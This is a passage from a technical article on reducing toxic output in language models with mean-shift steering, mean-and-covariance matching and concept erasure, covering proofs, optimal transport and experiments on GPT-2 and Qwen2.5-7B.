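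When the label of every state is available, an eraser can make an even smaller change. EleutherAI's blog post *Oracle LEACE* proves that the best such eraser shifts each class by a fixed amount along the difference vector. If the classes are equally large, toxic states move by $\tfrac12 d$ and non-toxic states by $-\tfrac12 d$, so the two means meet halfway. Mean shift keeps the non-toxic states in place, so the toxic states have to move by the full $d$.

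### The smallest change that equalises the means

Proposition 4.1 of Singh and colleagues considers every map $s$ that applies one affine formula to toxic states and leaves non-toxic states unchanged. Among those that make the class means equal, it identifies the map with the smallest expected squared movement, $\mathbb{E}\,\|s(h)-h\|^2$. The solution is

$$s(h)=\begin{cases} h+d & \text{if the text is toxic,}\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

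Singh and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but Jensen's inequality gives a shorter proof. The non-toxic mean does not move, so the toxic states must have the mean $\mu_n$ after the map. Their average displacement is therefore $\mu_n-\mu_t=d$, whatever happens to individual states. Squared length is a convex function, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|s(h)-h\|^2\,\big|\,\text{toxic}\big]\ \ge\ \big\|\mathbb{E}[s(h)-h\,|\,\text{toxic}]\big\|^2=\|d\|^2 .$$

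The two sides are equal only if every toxic state moves by $d$. Variation in the displacements increases the average squared movement without bringing the means closer.

This proof does not use the assumption that the map is affine, so it also covers neural networks and maps with a random component. A more flexible map therefore cannot equalise the means with less squared movement. The proof also holds if some dimensions are weighted more than others, provided the weights are the same for every state.

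Non-toxic states do not move, so the smallest possible cost over all texts is

$$p\,\|d\|^2 .$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class means were (4, 1) and (1, 5), so the squared length of the difference vector was 25. With equally many toxic and non-toxic texts, mean shift moves the hidden states by an average squared distance of 12.5. For the eraser in *Oracle LEACE*, this average is $p(1-p)\|d\|^2$, or 6.25. Mean shift leaves non-toxic text unchanged, which doubles the squared movement but brings the average toxic state to the non-toxic mean instead of halfway there.

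Singh and colleagues add that the matrix in the solution may not be unique when the toxic states do not vary in every direction. This will happen in GPT-2 large if a developer uses 1,280 toxic sentences or fewer, because their states cannot spread over all 1,280 dimensions around their mean. The different matrices have the same effect on every toxic state in the sample, since the inequality allows only one displacement, but they can have different effects on new states.

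### Matching the spread

Mean shift moves the toxic states without changing their spread, and the spread also affects word probabilities. For example, a vocabulary might contain only two words, one of them a swearword. If the swearword's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other word's) are −5 in half of the harmless texts and −3 in the other half, its average probability is 2.7%. If they are −5 in half of the toxic texts and 3 in the other half, its average probability there is 48%. Mean shift lowers both toxic values by 3, to −8 and 0. The average log-odds now equal those of harmless text, but the average probability is still 25%, because the swearword has a 50% probability in half of the toxic texts. Also reducing the toxic values' distance from their mean by a factor of four would give −5 and −3, which lowers the average probability to 2.7%.

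Proposition 4.2 of Singh and colleagues adds this squeezing. It requires the toxic states to have both the mean and the covariance matrix of the non-toxic states, where the covariance matrix records the variance of each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The solution is

$$s(h)=\mu_n+A\,(h-\mu_t),\qquad A=\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_t^{1/2}\,\Sigma_n\,\Sigma_t^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_t^{-1/2},$$

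for toxic states, while non-toxic states again stay unchanged. The map measures a state's deviation from the toxic mean, stretches or compresses it with the matrix $A$, and adds the result to the non-toxic mean. If the two covariance matrices are equal, $A$ is the identity and the map becomes mean shift. Singh and colleagues call the map MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals".

In one dimension, $A$ is the ratio of the standard deviations, $\sigma_n/\sigma_t$. If the toxic states have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and the non-toxic states have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, then $A = 0.5$. The table compares the maps for three toxic states and includes a version with the opposite sign.

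| Toxic state | Mean shift | Scale factor 0.5 | Scale factor −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Average squared movement of all toxic states | 9 | 10 | 18 |

A toxic state at 8 lies two standard deviations from the toxic mean. Mean shift moves it to 5, four non-toxic standard deviations from the non-toxic mean, where non-toxic states are very rare. The scale factor of 0.5 places it at 3, two non-toxic standard deviations from the same mean. Matching the spread adds one unit of squared movement in this example.

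Singh and colleagues also prove that this map makes the average squared distance between two toxic states equal to that between a toxic and a non-toxic state. Mean shift does not guarantee this. In the example, the average squared distance after mean shift is 8 between two toxic states and 5 between a toxic and a non-toxic state. After mean-and-covariance matching, both values are 2. However, these are averages over all pairs, so small clusters of toxic states can survive.

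The additional statistics require more data. A covariance matrix in 1,280 dimensions has 819,840 distinct entries, while a mean has 1,280. The formula also requires both matrices to be invertible, so each class needs at least 1,281 sentences unless the developer reduces the number of dimensions or stabilises the estimate.

### Both signs satisfy the constraints

In their appendix, Singh and colleagues remark that the constraints on the mean and covariance fully determine the map, which would make the least-movement criterion irrelevant. The table contains a counterexample. Scaling the toxic states by $w$ matches their variance to that of the non-toxic states if $w^2\sigma_t^2=\sigma_n^2$. Both $w=\sigma_n/\sigma_t$ and $w=-\sigma_n/\sigma_t$ satisfy this, and for each an added constant makes the means equal, so two different maps meet the constraints.

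The negative factor reverses the order of the toxic states, so the state at 8 moves below the non-toxic mean and the state at 0 moves above it. If the toxic states are normally distributed, the two maps produce identical distributions, and no measurement of the shifted states as a group could tell the maps apart. The maps still differ in where they send each original state, which matters for preserving the rest of a text's meaning.

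The least-movement criterion decides between them. For any map that gives toxic states the required mean and variance, the average squared movement in one dimension is

$$(\mu_n-\mu_t)^2+\sigma_t^2+\sigma_n^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(h,h'),$$

where $h'$ is the state after the map. Only the covariance between the old and new states is still free. It can be at most $\sigma_t\sigma_n$, and it reaches this value only if $h'$ increases linearly with $h$. The positive sign therefore wins, and it wins against non-affine maps too.

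In two or more dimensions, infinitely many matrices satisfy the constraints, because $\Sigma_n^{1/2}Q\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}$ produces the right covariance for any rotation or reflection $Q$. The same criterion selects the matrix $A$ from among them. Proposition 4.2 is thus correct, but its proof in the appendix is incomplete because it treats the problem as convex. The permitted scale factors do not form a convex set. In the example, 0.5 and −0.5 satisfy the variance constraint, but their average, 0, does not.

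### The link to optimal transport

Optimal transport theory describes how to turn one complete distribution into another with the least movement, again measured as the average squared distance that points travel. In one dimension, the solution keeps every state at the same percentile. For example, a state at the 90th percentile of the toxic distribution moves to the 90th percentile of the non-toxic distribution.

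When both distributions are Gaussian (normal), the mean-and-covariance matching map is the optimal transport map, a result Singh and colleagues take from a 1984 paper by Martin Knott and Cyril Smith. A mean and a covariance matrix determine a Gaussian distribution completely, so for Gaussian states with known labels, the map gives the two classes identical distributions. No classifier can then distinguish them, which is a much stronger guarantee than guardedness.

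Real hidden states may not be Gaussian. If threats and casual swearing form separate clusters, one affine map cannot turn them into a single cluster of harmless states. The map still equalises the means and covariances of the toxic and non-toxic classes, but this no longer guarantees that every classifier will fail to tell them apart.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, use the one-dimensional theory to place earlier steering methods in a common framework. For Gaussian values, the transport map is

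$$T(a)=\frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_t}\,(a-\mu_t)+\mu_n,$$

and mean shift is the special case in which both classes have the same standard deviation. They measured the standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma-2-2B and found that they differ. They also found that most of the distributions have a single peak, which makes a linear map a reasonable approximation. Where the spreads differ, a constant shift can overshoot or undershoot, and may push states into regions the model did not encounter in training.

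Rodríguez and colleagues treat each dimension of the hidden state separately, because estimating transport maps in many dimensions takes too much data. This ignores correlations between dimensions. Suppose two dimensions rise and fall together in toxic text but move in opposite directions in harmless text, and each has the same variance in both classes. Separate maps then only shift the mean and leave the difference in correlation unchanged, while a map that uses the full covariance removes it.

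### The true label and the nearest-mean test

Both propositions assume that the map knows whether each text is toxic, but the nearest-mean test only estimates this. The effect of its mistakes is easy to calculate. If the test leads the software to shift a share $r_t$ of the toxic states and a share $r_n$ of the non-toxic states, the difference between the class means becomes

$$(1-r_t+r_n)\,d .$$

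With true labels, $r_t=1$ and $r_n=0$, and the difference disappears. A test that is right 90% of the time in both classes leaves 20% of the difference. A strength of 1.25 would remove the rest but would also push non-toxic states wrongly identified as toxic further.

If a developer shifts every state, both shares are 1 and the difference does not shrink. Both class means move by $d$, and a linear classifier can separate the classes as well as before once its threshold has moved too. Proposition 4.1 therefore does not support shifting every state. Yet in Singh and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 large, doing so reduced toxicity more than shifting states selectively. This strongly suggests that something other than guardedness makes the output less toxic. Moving the states to a region where the model gives abusive words low scores seems to matter more.

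The theorem also concerns the model's own distribution of texts, not the Jigsaw comments used to compute the class means. He and colleagues point out that even LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit the map, not on new examples. During generation, the new examples are half-written texts that earlier shifts have already influenced.

### What equal means leave in place

A nonlinear classifier can use differences in the spread of the states to tell the classes apart. In the one-dimensional example, mean shift leaves both classes centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 2 for toxic text and 1 for non-toxic text. If the states are Gaussian, labelling every state more than about 1.36 from the centre as toxic is right about 66% of the time. Small differences in spread add up over many dimensions. With 1,280 independent dimensions and standard deviations only 10% larger for toxic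 text, a rule based on distance from the common mean would be right about 99% of the time.

The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so they could in principle recover toxicity in this way after a shift at an earlier layer. Even a shift at the last layer is followed by a nonlinear step, the conversion of word scores into probabilities. Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier can recover an erased concept from the probabilities of a multi-class logistic classifier, which has the same form as an output layer.

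Using the true label can even make a concept easier to recover. Suppose a feature takes only the values 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.6 in toxic text and 0.4 in harmless text. The best guess from this feature is right 60% of the time. Mean shift subtracts 0.2 from the toxic values, which become −0.2 and 0.8, while the harmless values remain 0 and 1. The means are now equal, but anyone who knows the four values can identify every text. EleutherAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited with true labels often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data. A frozen language model cannot learn these traces of the label. The nearest-mean version avoids the problem because its edit depends only on the hidden state, and processing a state without outside information cannot add information about the label.

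Equal means over all texts also do not imply equal means within each topic. Let one coordinate be 1 for toxic text and 0 otherwise, and another be 1 for politics and 0 for sport. If 80% of the toxic comments and 40% of the harmless ones are about politics, the difference vector is (−1, −0.4). A toxic political comment at (1, 1) moves to (0, 0.6), while a harmless political comment stays at (0, 1). The shift removes the toxicity but also moves the comment 40% of the way toward sport.

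He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a binary concept is associated with a binary task label, such as topic. If the concept's two classes have equal means both overall and within each topic, the mean can no longer depend on the topic. A map must therefore either break one of these equalities or remove the linear information about the topic. In their medical application, chest X-ray data processed with LEACE still revealed whether patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube.

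A guarantee that no classifier can detect the concept needs stronger assumptions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that achieving this without damaging the states is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arise, since a concept could be present in a form as hard to read as an encrypted message. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proves such a guarantee for an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and reconstructs it. If the compressed version is statistically independent of the concept, and the network can reconstruct the original perfectly from it and the concept label, then the compressed version retains everything except the concept. The theorem assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept, which is doubtful for toxicity if abuse is more common in some topics. It also does not guarantee that training will reach perfect independence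 and reconstruction.

### Distance moved and text changed

The two propositions minimise movement in the space of hidden states, which does not necessarily minimise the change in the text a reader sees. At the last layer, a long move leaves the word probabilities unchanged if it adds the same amount to every word's score, while a very short move can change the most probable word if two words are almost tied.

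For a small move $\delta$ at the last layer, the change in the distribution of the next word (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F(h)\,\delta .$$

The matrix $F(h)$ describes how sensitive the next-word probabilities are to small changes in the state $h$. It is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next word, and larger when several words are plausible. Belrose and colleagues defend squared distance as a local approximation to any such measure of change, and the same LEACE solution is optimal for every fixed matrix. The Jensen argument shows that this is also true of mean shift. But a constant shift is no longer optimal when the sensitivity varies from state to state, as it does here.

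Suppose two equally common toxic states in one dimension have sensitivities 1 and 9, and must move by an average of 3 to equalise the class means. The change in the model's predictions is measured as sensitivity times squared displacement, leaving out the factor ½. Moving both states by 3 gives an average change of 45. Moving the less sensitive state by 5.4 and the more sensitive one by 0.6 also equalises the means, but gives an average change of only 16.2. So although mean shift is the shortest move, it isn't the one that changes the model's predictions least.

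The distance an edit moves hidden states is still a useful guide to how much damage it does. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with Spectral Attribute Removal, which also equalises the means but moves states further because it ignores correlations between dimensions. LEACE did less damage in all seven models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with Spectral Attribute Removal. Even so, LEACE, the smallest edit that meets the constraint, made the error two and a half times as large, so the smallest edit can still have a large effect.

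None of the theorems bounds the probability of an insult or the toxicity score of a finished continuation in terms of the distance the hidden states moved. Random sampling also makes the text harder to predict from that distance, because a slight change in one token's probability can lead to an entirely different sentence.

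## Generation experiments on GPT-2

The first experiments on reducing toxic text with a mean shift used GPT-2. Jorgensen and colleagues steered the smallest GPT-2 in 2023, and Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2 large in 2024. Newer models have long surpassed both. In October 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* repeated the test of mean shift on Qwen2.5-7B, which has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 large's 774 million. GPT-2 large is still useful for comparisons because researchers had already tried half a dozen other methods on it with the same prompts.

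### Mean shift on GPT-2 large

Singh and colleagues used the seven-step procedure described earlier. They computed the class means from Jigsaw sentences and applied the full shift at the last layer to hidden states closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. They ran the same experiment with mean-and-covariance matching.

The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) drew at random from RealToxicityPrompts for *DExperts*. Each prompt had the usual 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, giving 250,000 texts for each method. Singh and colleagues scored the texts' toxicity with Perspective API and measured their perplexity with GPT-2 XL. They also measured the steered model's own perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In another experiment, they shifted every state without applying the nearest-mean test first. The percentages in the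 table are changes from the unmodified model, calculated from the published figures.

| Version | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, untouched | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift, selective | 0.33 (−15%) | 0.16 (−36%) | 28.00 (+14%) | 22.72 (+0.5%) |
| Mean-and-covariance matching, selective | 0.29 (−26%) | 0.09 (−64%) | 30.7 (+24%) | 24.2 (+7%) |
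| Mean shift, all states | 0.28 (−28%) | 0.11 (−56%) | 32.4 (+31%) | 23.65 (+5%) |
| Mean-and-covariance matching, all states | 0.17 (−56%) | 0.03 (−88%) | 36.44 (+48%) | 54.0 (+139%) |

Singh and colleagues summarise their main result as a reduction of "almost 25%" in expected maximum toxicity. This fits selective mean-and-covariance matching, which achieved a reduction of between 23% and 28%, allowing for rounding in the reported figures. Selective mean shift achieved only about 15%, or at most 18% allowing for rounding.

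Toxicity probability fell more steeply than expected maximum toxicity because it depends on a threshold. If the toxicity score of a prompt's worst continuation drops from 0.55 to 0.45, the average barely changes, but the prompt no longer counts as toxic. The toxicity probability for the unmodified model comes from *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023), which counts the prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25. Singh and colleagues very likely use the same measure in their own rows, although they describe it as a share of completions. If 16% of all completions were toxic, many more than 16% of the prompts would probably have produced one, and expected maximum toxicity would not have fallen. On this reading, GPT-2 large produced at least one toxic continuation for about 2,500 of the 10,000 harmless prompts, and selective mean shift reduced this to about 1,600.

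With so many prompts, chance has little effect on these differences. The standard error of the difference between 0.25 and 0.16 is about 0.006. The choice of Jigsaw sentences could affect the results more, but Singh and colleagues report results for only one pair of class means.

They also print six pairs of continuations but don't state which of the two maps they used. After a prompt praising the ingenuity behind "creating this little", the untouched model continued with a swearword, while the steered model wrote "tool that you might not even know exists today". Another steered continuation was non-toxic but ended ungrammatically with "climate science science science". Such repetition was not typical of mean shift. The ratio of different words to all words stayed at 0.58 with selective mean shift and fell to 0.54 with selective mean-and-covariance matching.

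### Shifting every state

For both maps, shifting every hidden state reduced toxicity more than shifting only those closer to the toxic mean. One likely reason is that the nearest-mean test is based on the text so far, which is usually harmless in this experiment. Just before the first swearword, the hidden state may still be closer to the non-toxic mean, so the software doesn't shift it. Without the test, the software shifts this state too, which makes the swearword less likely.

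The results on WikiText-2 allow a rough estimate of how often the test triggers a shift in ordinary prose. The logarithm of perplexity is an average over the text. If each shifted state raises it by the same amount on average, then the rise with the test, divided by the rise without it, equals the share of states that the software shifted. For mean shift this gives

$$\frac{\ln(22.72/22.6)}{\ln(23.65/22.6)}\approx 0.12 .$$

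The same calculation for mean-and-covariance matching gives about 0.08. The two estimates should agree because both maps use the same test, and they are reasonably close. Roughly one in ten states from the Wikipedia text therefore lies nearer the toxic mean. This estimate could be quite wrong if a shift affects states on the toxic side differently, but it explains why selective mean shift left the model's predictions on Wikipedia text almost unchanged.

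Applying mean-and-covariance matching to every state gave the lowest toxicity in the study, but Singh and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it more than doubled the perplexity on WikiText-2. It probably does so much more damage than mean shift because it shrinks the differences between harmless contexts, and choosing the right next word depends on those differences. In the one-dimensional example used earlier, the toxic states have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and the non-toxic states have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The map that matches toxic states to non-toxic ones is $s(h) = 0.5h - 1$. Applying it to the non-toxic states as well moves their mean to −0.5 and halves the differences between them, reducing their standard deviation to 0.5. Mean shift moves the same states to a mean of −2 but preserves their differences.

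Shifting every state by the difference vector is a more reasonable compromise. It lowered expected maximum toxicity by 28%, nearly twice as much as the selective version, and raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by only 5%. It did slightly better on both measures than selective mean-and-covariance matching, although its toxicity probability was higher (0.11 against 0.09) and its output had a higher perplexity. Singh and colleagues prefer selective application because it preserves the meaning of harmless text. For a user who cares mainly about that, the selective shift's half per cent rise in perplexity is a strong argument for using it.

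### Comparison with other methods

Singh and colleagues compare their maps with six earlier methods, using figures that Pozzobon and colleagues published. DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) continues the training of GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. PPLM (plug and play language models) leaves the weights unchanged and uses the gradients of a toxicity classifier to adjust the hidden states at every step. UDDIA uses the same classifier and adds a procedure that selects the layers to adjust. GeDi and DExperts use additional language models to change the word scores, and Goodtriever changes them by searching a store of labelled comments.

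| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, untouched | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | Nothing |
| PPLM | 0.38 | 0.24 | 32.58 | A classifier and its gradients at every step |
| Mean shift, selective | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | Two class means |
| Mean-and-covariance matching, selective | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | Two class means and covariance matrices |
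| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.27 | Further training on 63 million tokens |
| GeDi | 0.24 | 0.06 | 48.12 | A second language model trained on labelled comments |
| UDDIA | 0.24 | 0.04 | 26.83 | A classifier and optimisation during generation |
| Goodtriever | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.11 | A searchable store of labelled comments |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 | Two further trained language models |

Selective mean shift clearly beat only one of the six earlier methods, PPLM, which was so slow that Liu and colleagues tested it on just 1,000 prompts. Singh and colleagues describe their results as on a par with DAPT, which is fair for mean-and-covariance matching but not for mean shift. DExperts reduced expected maximum toxicity by 46%, three times as much as mean shift, and its output had slightly lower perplexity, so mean shift's weaker effect did not come with better fluency.

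Perspective API changes over time, so these comparisons may be unreliable. GPT-2 large scored 0.527 on the same prompts in 2021 and 0.39 two years later, when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the earlier methods' texts with one version of the classifier. Singh and colleagues do not mention rescoring those texts together with their own. If they used a later version that gives lower scores, part of the apparent improvement from mean shift would come from the change in classifier. The comparison between selective and general application does not have this problem if they scored both at about the same time.

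The main argument for mean shift is that it avoids the training or gradient calculations that most other methods need, which can take a lot of computing time. On the computer that Liu and colleagues used, PPLM took 25.39 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation, 270 times as long as GPT-2 large on its own. DExperts needs one model trained on non-toxic comments and another trained on toxic comments. Training the large versions took about 16 hours on a single graphics processor. Both models then have to run alongside GPT-2 at every step, so generation takes about three times as long as with GPT-2 alone.

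However, DExperts can need much less computation than this. Liu and colleagues trained the smallest versions of the two additional models in about three hours, and these reduced toxicity at least as well as the large ones. In another test, they trained each additional model on about 650 comments in roughly three minutes and still reduced toxicity to about the level of GeDi. Others can also reuse the trained models, as *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) did in a replication on GPT-2. Mean shift avoids the additional memory and slower generation, but it may save only a few minutes of preparation.

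Goodtriever is an exception to Singh and colleagues' claim that every competing method needs training or gradients. Like mean shift, it starts from the hidden states of labelled comments, but instead of averaging them, it stores the hidden state at every position along with the word that came next. During generation, it finds the 1,024 states closest to the current one in the toxic store and another 1,024 in the non-toxic store. It then raises the scores of words that followed the non-toxic neighbours and lowers the scores of words that followed the toxic ones. This made generation 77% slower. The full stores hold about 51 million tokens, but stores with 1.5 million gave the same expected maximum toxicity, 0.22.

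Goodtriever's 44% reduction suggests that the hidden states contain information about toxicity that averaging discards. However, Goodtriever also has access to the words that followed each state, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

### Why mean shift fell short

Singh and colleagues give two possible reasons why their maps did not match the best methods. Affine maps may be too simple, and the class means were computed at the ends of sentences, whereas the shift was applied at every token.

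A comparison with DExperts supports the first reason. A last-layer shift gives each word nearly the same bonus or penalty in every context, whereas DExperts calculates the word scores as

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-}),$$

where $z$ contains the scores from GPT-2, and $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ contain those from the models trained on non-toxic and toxic comments. Both of the trained models process the text so far, so the adjustment depends on the context. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic model gives the next word "her" a higher score than "his", so DExperts lowers the probability of "her" at this point. Mean shift could do this only with a general penalty on "her", which would also affect countless harmless sentences.

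The second reason is harder to assess, because using sentence ends affects the difference vector and the nearest-mean test in different ways. Suppose that hidden states in the middle of a sentence differ from those at the end by the same average vector $o$ in both classes. The vector cancels when the toxic mean is subtracted from the non-toxic one, so the difference vector is correct for both positions. It does not cancel in the test, because it changes a state's position $s(h)$ relative to the boundary:

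$$s(h+o) = s(h) + \frac{d\cdot o}{\|d\|^2}.$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the difference vector was (−3, 4). If $o$ is (−1, 1), the position of every mid-sentence state rises by 7/25, or 0.28. A toxic state that should be at −0.2 then appears at 0.08, so the software does not shift it. If $o$ had the opposite sign, the software would shift too many harmless states.

Selective mean shift left expected maximum toxicity at 0.33, which is 0.12 above DExperts. Without the test, it was 0.28. If shifting additional states never makes the output more toxic, a perfect test could not do better than 0.28. The test's mistakes would then account for at most 0.05 of the gap, and the remaining 0.07 would have other causes.

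Estimating the difference vector at sentence ends could also make it worse if the two classes differ there in another way than they do mid-sentence. Later evidence suggests that this does not make the shift too weak. Makarov compared maps estimated from the last token of each comment with maps estimated from all tokens, on the newer models Gemma and Granite. At equal strength, the last-token maps left less toxicity because their difference vector pushes harder per unit of strength. They may not be better overall, since a harder push may also do more damage, and the result may not hold for GPT-2.

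Differences in tuning may also have contributed to the gap. Liu and colleagues chose a strength of 2.0 for DExperts after comparing how different strengths affected toxicity and fluency, and Pozzobon and colleagues tuned Goodtriever similarly. Singh and colleagues report only the full shift. A stronger shift might have reduced toxicity further, but it probably would not have closed the gap, because mean shift's output already had higher perplexity than DExperts' output.

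### Toxic comments as prompts on GPT-2 small

Singh and colleagues tested only harmless prompts, whereas Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) prompts made from toxic comments. They cut 100 comments in half and discarded those that were too long, which left 95 prompts. The model had to continue an insult or a rant that had already begun.

Jorgensen and colleagues used mean-centring, which subtracts the average hidden state of general text (here 200 documents like those in GPT-2's training data) from that of the desired text, without using a toxic mean. They tried two sets of desired texts. The non-toxic set contained Jigsaw comments with a score of zero on all seven toxicity labels. The loving set came from 500 requests to GPT-3.5 for a short paragraph of loving text. They compared the two mean-centred vectors with the loving average without the subtraction, with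 the vector "Love" minus "Hate" from Activation Addition, and with the unsteered model.

A classifier trained on Jigsaw comments scored the toxicity of the continuations, and another trained on film reviews scored how positive they were. Jorgensen and colleagues tried a range of strengths and kept those that gave the lowest toxicity: 80 for the non-toxic vector, 65 for the loving vector and 5 for "Love" minus "Hate".

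The centred loving vector produced the least toxic and most positive text of all the methods. It did better than the uncentred loving average, which is consistent with the view that the offset common to all hidden states interferes with steering. The non-toxic vector also reduced toxicity but made the text only slightly more positive.

The difference in sentiment comes from what the texts in each set have in common. Every loving paragraph is affectionate, and many use the same phrases about light, warmth and gratitude. Averaging preserves what the texts share, so affection makes up a large part of the vector, and a classifier trained on film reviews rates affectionate text as positive. The non-toxic comments only had to be free of abuse. Of the five that Jorgensen and colleagues print, three contain praise, one asks when a product will be available, and one is a long string of the letters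 F and U. The average over such comments contains some friendliness, but much less than the average over the loving paragraphs.

The non-toxic vector also contains less of the contrast between toxic and non-toxic text than mean shift would. Most web text is harmless, so subtracting its average from that of non-toxic comments leaves only a small difference in toxicity. Suppose toxicity is 1 in toxic text and 0 in all other text, and 4% of the training documents are toxic, close to the share that Gehman and colleagues measured. The average training text then has a toxicity of 0.04, so the non-toxic vector reduces toxicity by 0.04, while subtracting a toxic mean would reduce it by 1, or 25 times as much. Scaling up the vector can make up for this, but it also amplifies every other difference between Jigsaw comments and web pages, such as the comments' conversational style.

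The loving vector reduces toxicity by changing the subject as well as the tone. After a prompt of shouted abuse, the steered model wrote "I LOVE ME SO I LOVE LOVE", and after a crude question about an article, it described a woman who loved life and her family. This would be of little use to a developer who wants a model to answer a rude complaint calmly. The non-toxic vector keeps the tone closer to the original model's, but it also produced confused sentences.

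The experiment is weaker evidence than the one on GPT-2 large. It uses 95 prompts instead of 10,000, and Jorgensen and colleagues do not mention a separate set of prompts for choosing the strengths. Toxic prompts also do not always produce toxic continuations, and of the five unsteered continuations they print, only one is abusive and another turns from an insult to a website about athletes. Above all, they chose the strengths for low toxicity alone and did not measure fluency. Several printed continuations are barely coherent, especially those from "Love" minus "Hate", so some of the reduction in toxicity may come from text that is too incoherent to be insulting.

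## Comparisons on newer models

Mean shift also reduces toxic text in models newer than GPT-2, but how much depends heavily on the strength of the shift and the number of layers shifted. In tests on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a full shift at a single middle layer had almost no effect. Shifting many layers removed most of the toxic output when each layer's shift took into account the shifts at earlier layers. More complex maps improved on this by small or uncertain amounts.

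### The retest on Qwen2.5-7B

In October 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compared mean shift with three other methods on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Shauli Ravfogel co-wrote both this paper and the GPT-2 study by Singh and colleagues, so the comparison comes from someone who knows mean shift well, although its purpose is to present a new method.

The model continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that the experimenters had not used to fit the methods. It wrote 20 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. Detoxify, a free classifier that runs locally, scored the continuations. Each prompt had only one continuation, so the toxicity figure (presumably the average score) describes typical output, whereas the GPT-2 experiments measured the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt.

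The experimenters intervened after the final normalisation, at every step and without a nearest-mean test. Mean shift therefore gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty, as described earlier.

A method can also lower toxicity by changing the subject. To account for this, the researchers measured each continuation's topicality, or how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. They tried every method at several strengths and compared the methods at settings with similar topicality. All figures come from one run on one graphics processor, because the most probable token can differ between types of hardware.

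| Method and strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Mean shift, 1.5 | 0.095 | 3.74 | 0.358 |
| Activation addition, 1 | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| Mean-and-covariance matching, 0.5 | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Non-linear map, 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Activation addition, 1.5 | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| Mean-and-covariance matching, 0.9 | 0.034 | 5.28 | 0.302 |
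| Non-linear map, 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| Activation addition, 2 | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| Mean-and-covariance matching, 1.25 | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Non-linear map, 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

Mean shift lowered toxicity by 42% and raised perplexity by 9%. At their mildest settings, the other methods lowered toxicity by 52% to 55%. Of these, the non-linear map raised perplexity the least, by 11%.

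Part of mean shift's disadvantage is due to its setting, which kept the text closest to the prompt. For every 0.01 of topicality lost, mean shift removed 0.023 of toxicity, mean-and-covariance matching 0.024, the non-linear map 0.025 and activation addition 0.017. This calculation slightly favors mean shift, because the first reductions in toxicity lose the least topicality for their size. At strength 2, the non-linear map removed only 0.015 of toxicity for every 0.01 of topicality lost.

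Chance could also explain some of the differences. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with 1,000 prompts and averages this low, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.009. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between mean shift and the non-linear map is at most about 0.012, compared with an observed difference of 0.021. The actual standard error is probably smaller because both methods continued the same prompts. The differences of 0.002 to 0.004 among the other three methods are too small to rank them.

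### Mean shift and activation addition in the retest

The table has no row for mean shift at the stronger settings, but the rows for activation addition may indicate how mean shift would perform there, since both methods add a constant vector. The retest cites Turner and colleagues, who computed their vector from a single pair of prompts, but gives no formula that distinguishes activation addition from mean shift. In a related experiment on gender in Llama-2-7B, the experimenters fitted activation addition to the same hidden states as mean-and-covariance matching, which suggests that they used many examples to compute the vector there.

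If the two vectors differ only in length, the results for activation addition show how a stronger mean shift would perform. It could reduce toxicity to 0.029, but perplexity would almost double. The figures are compatible with this, since the weakest activation addition has lower toxicity, higher perplexity and lower topicality than mean shift at 1.5. If the vectors differ in direction, the table does not show how mean shift behaves at greater strengths.

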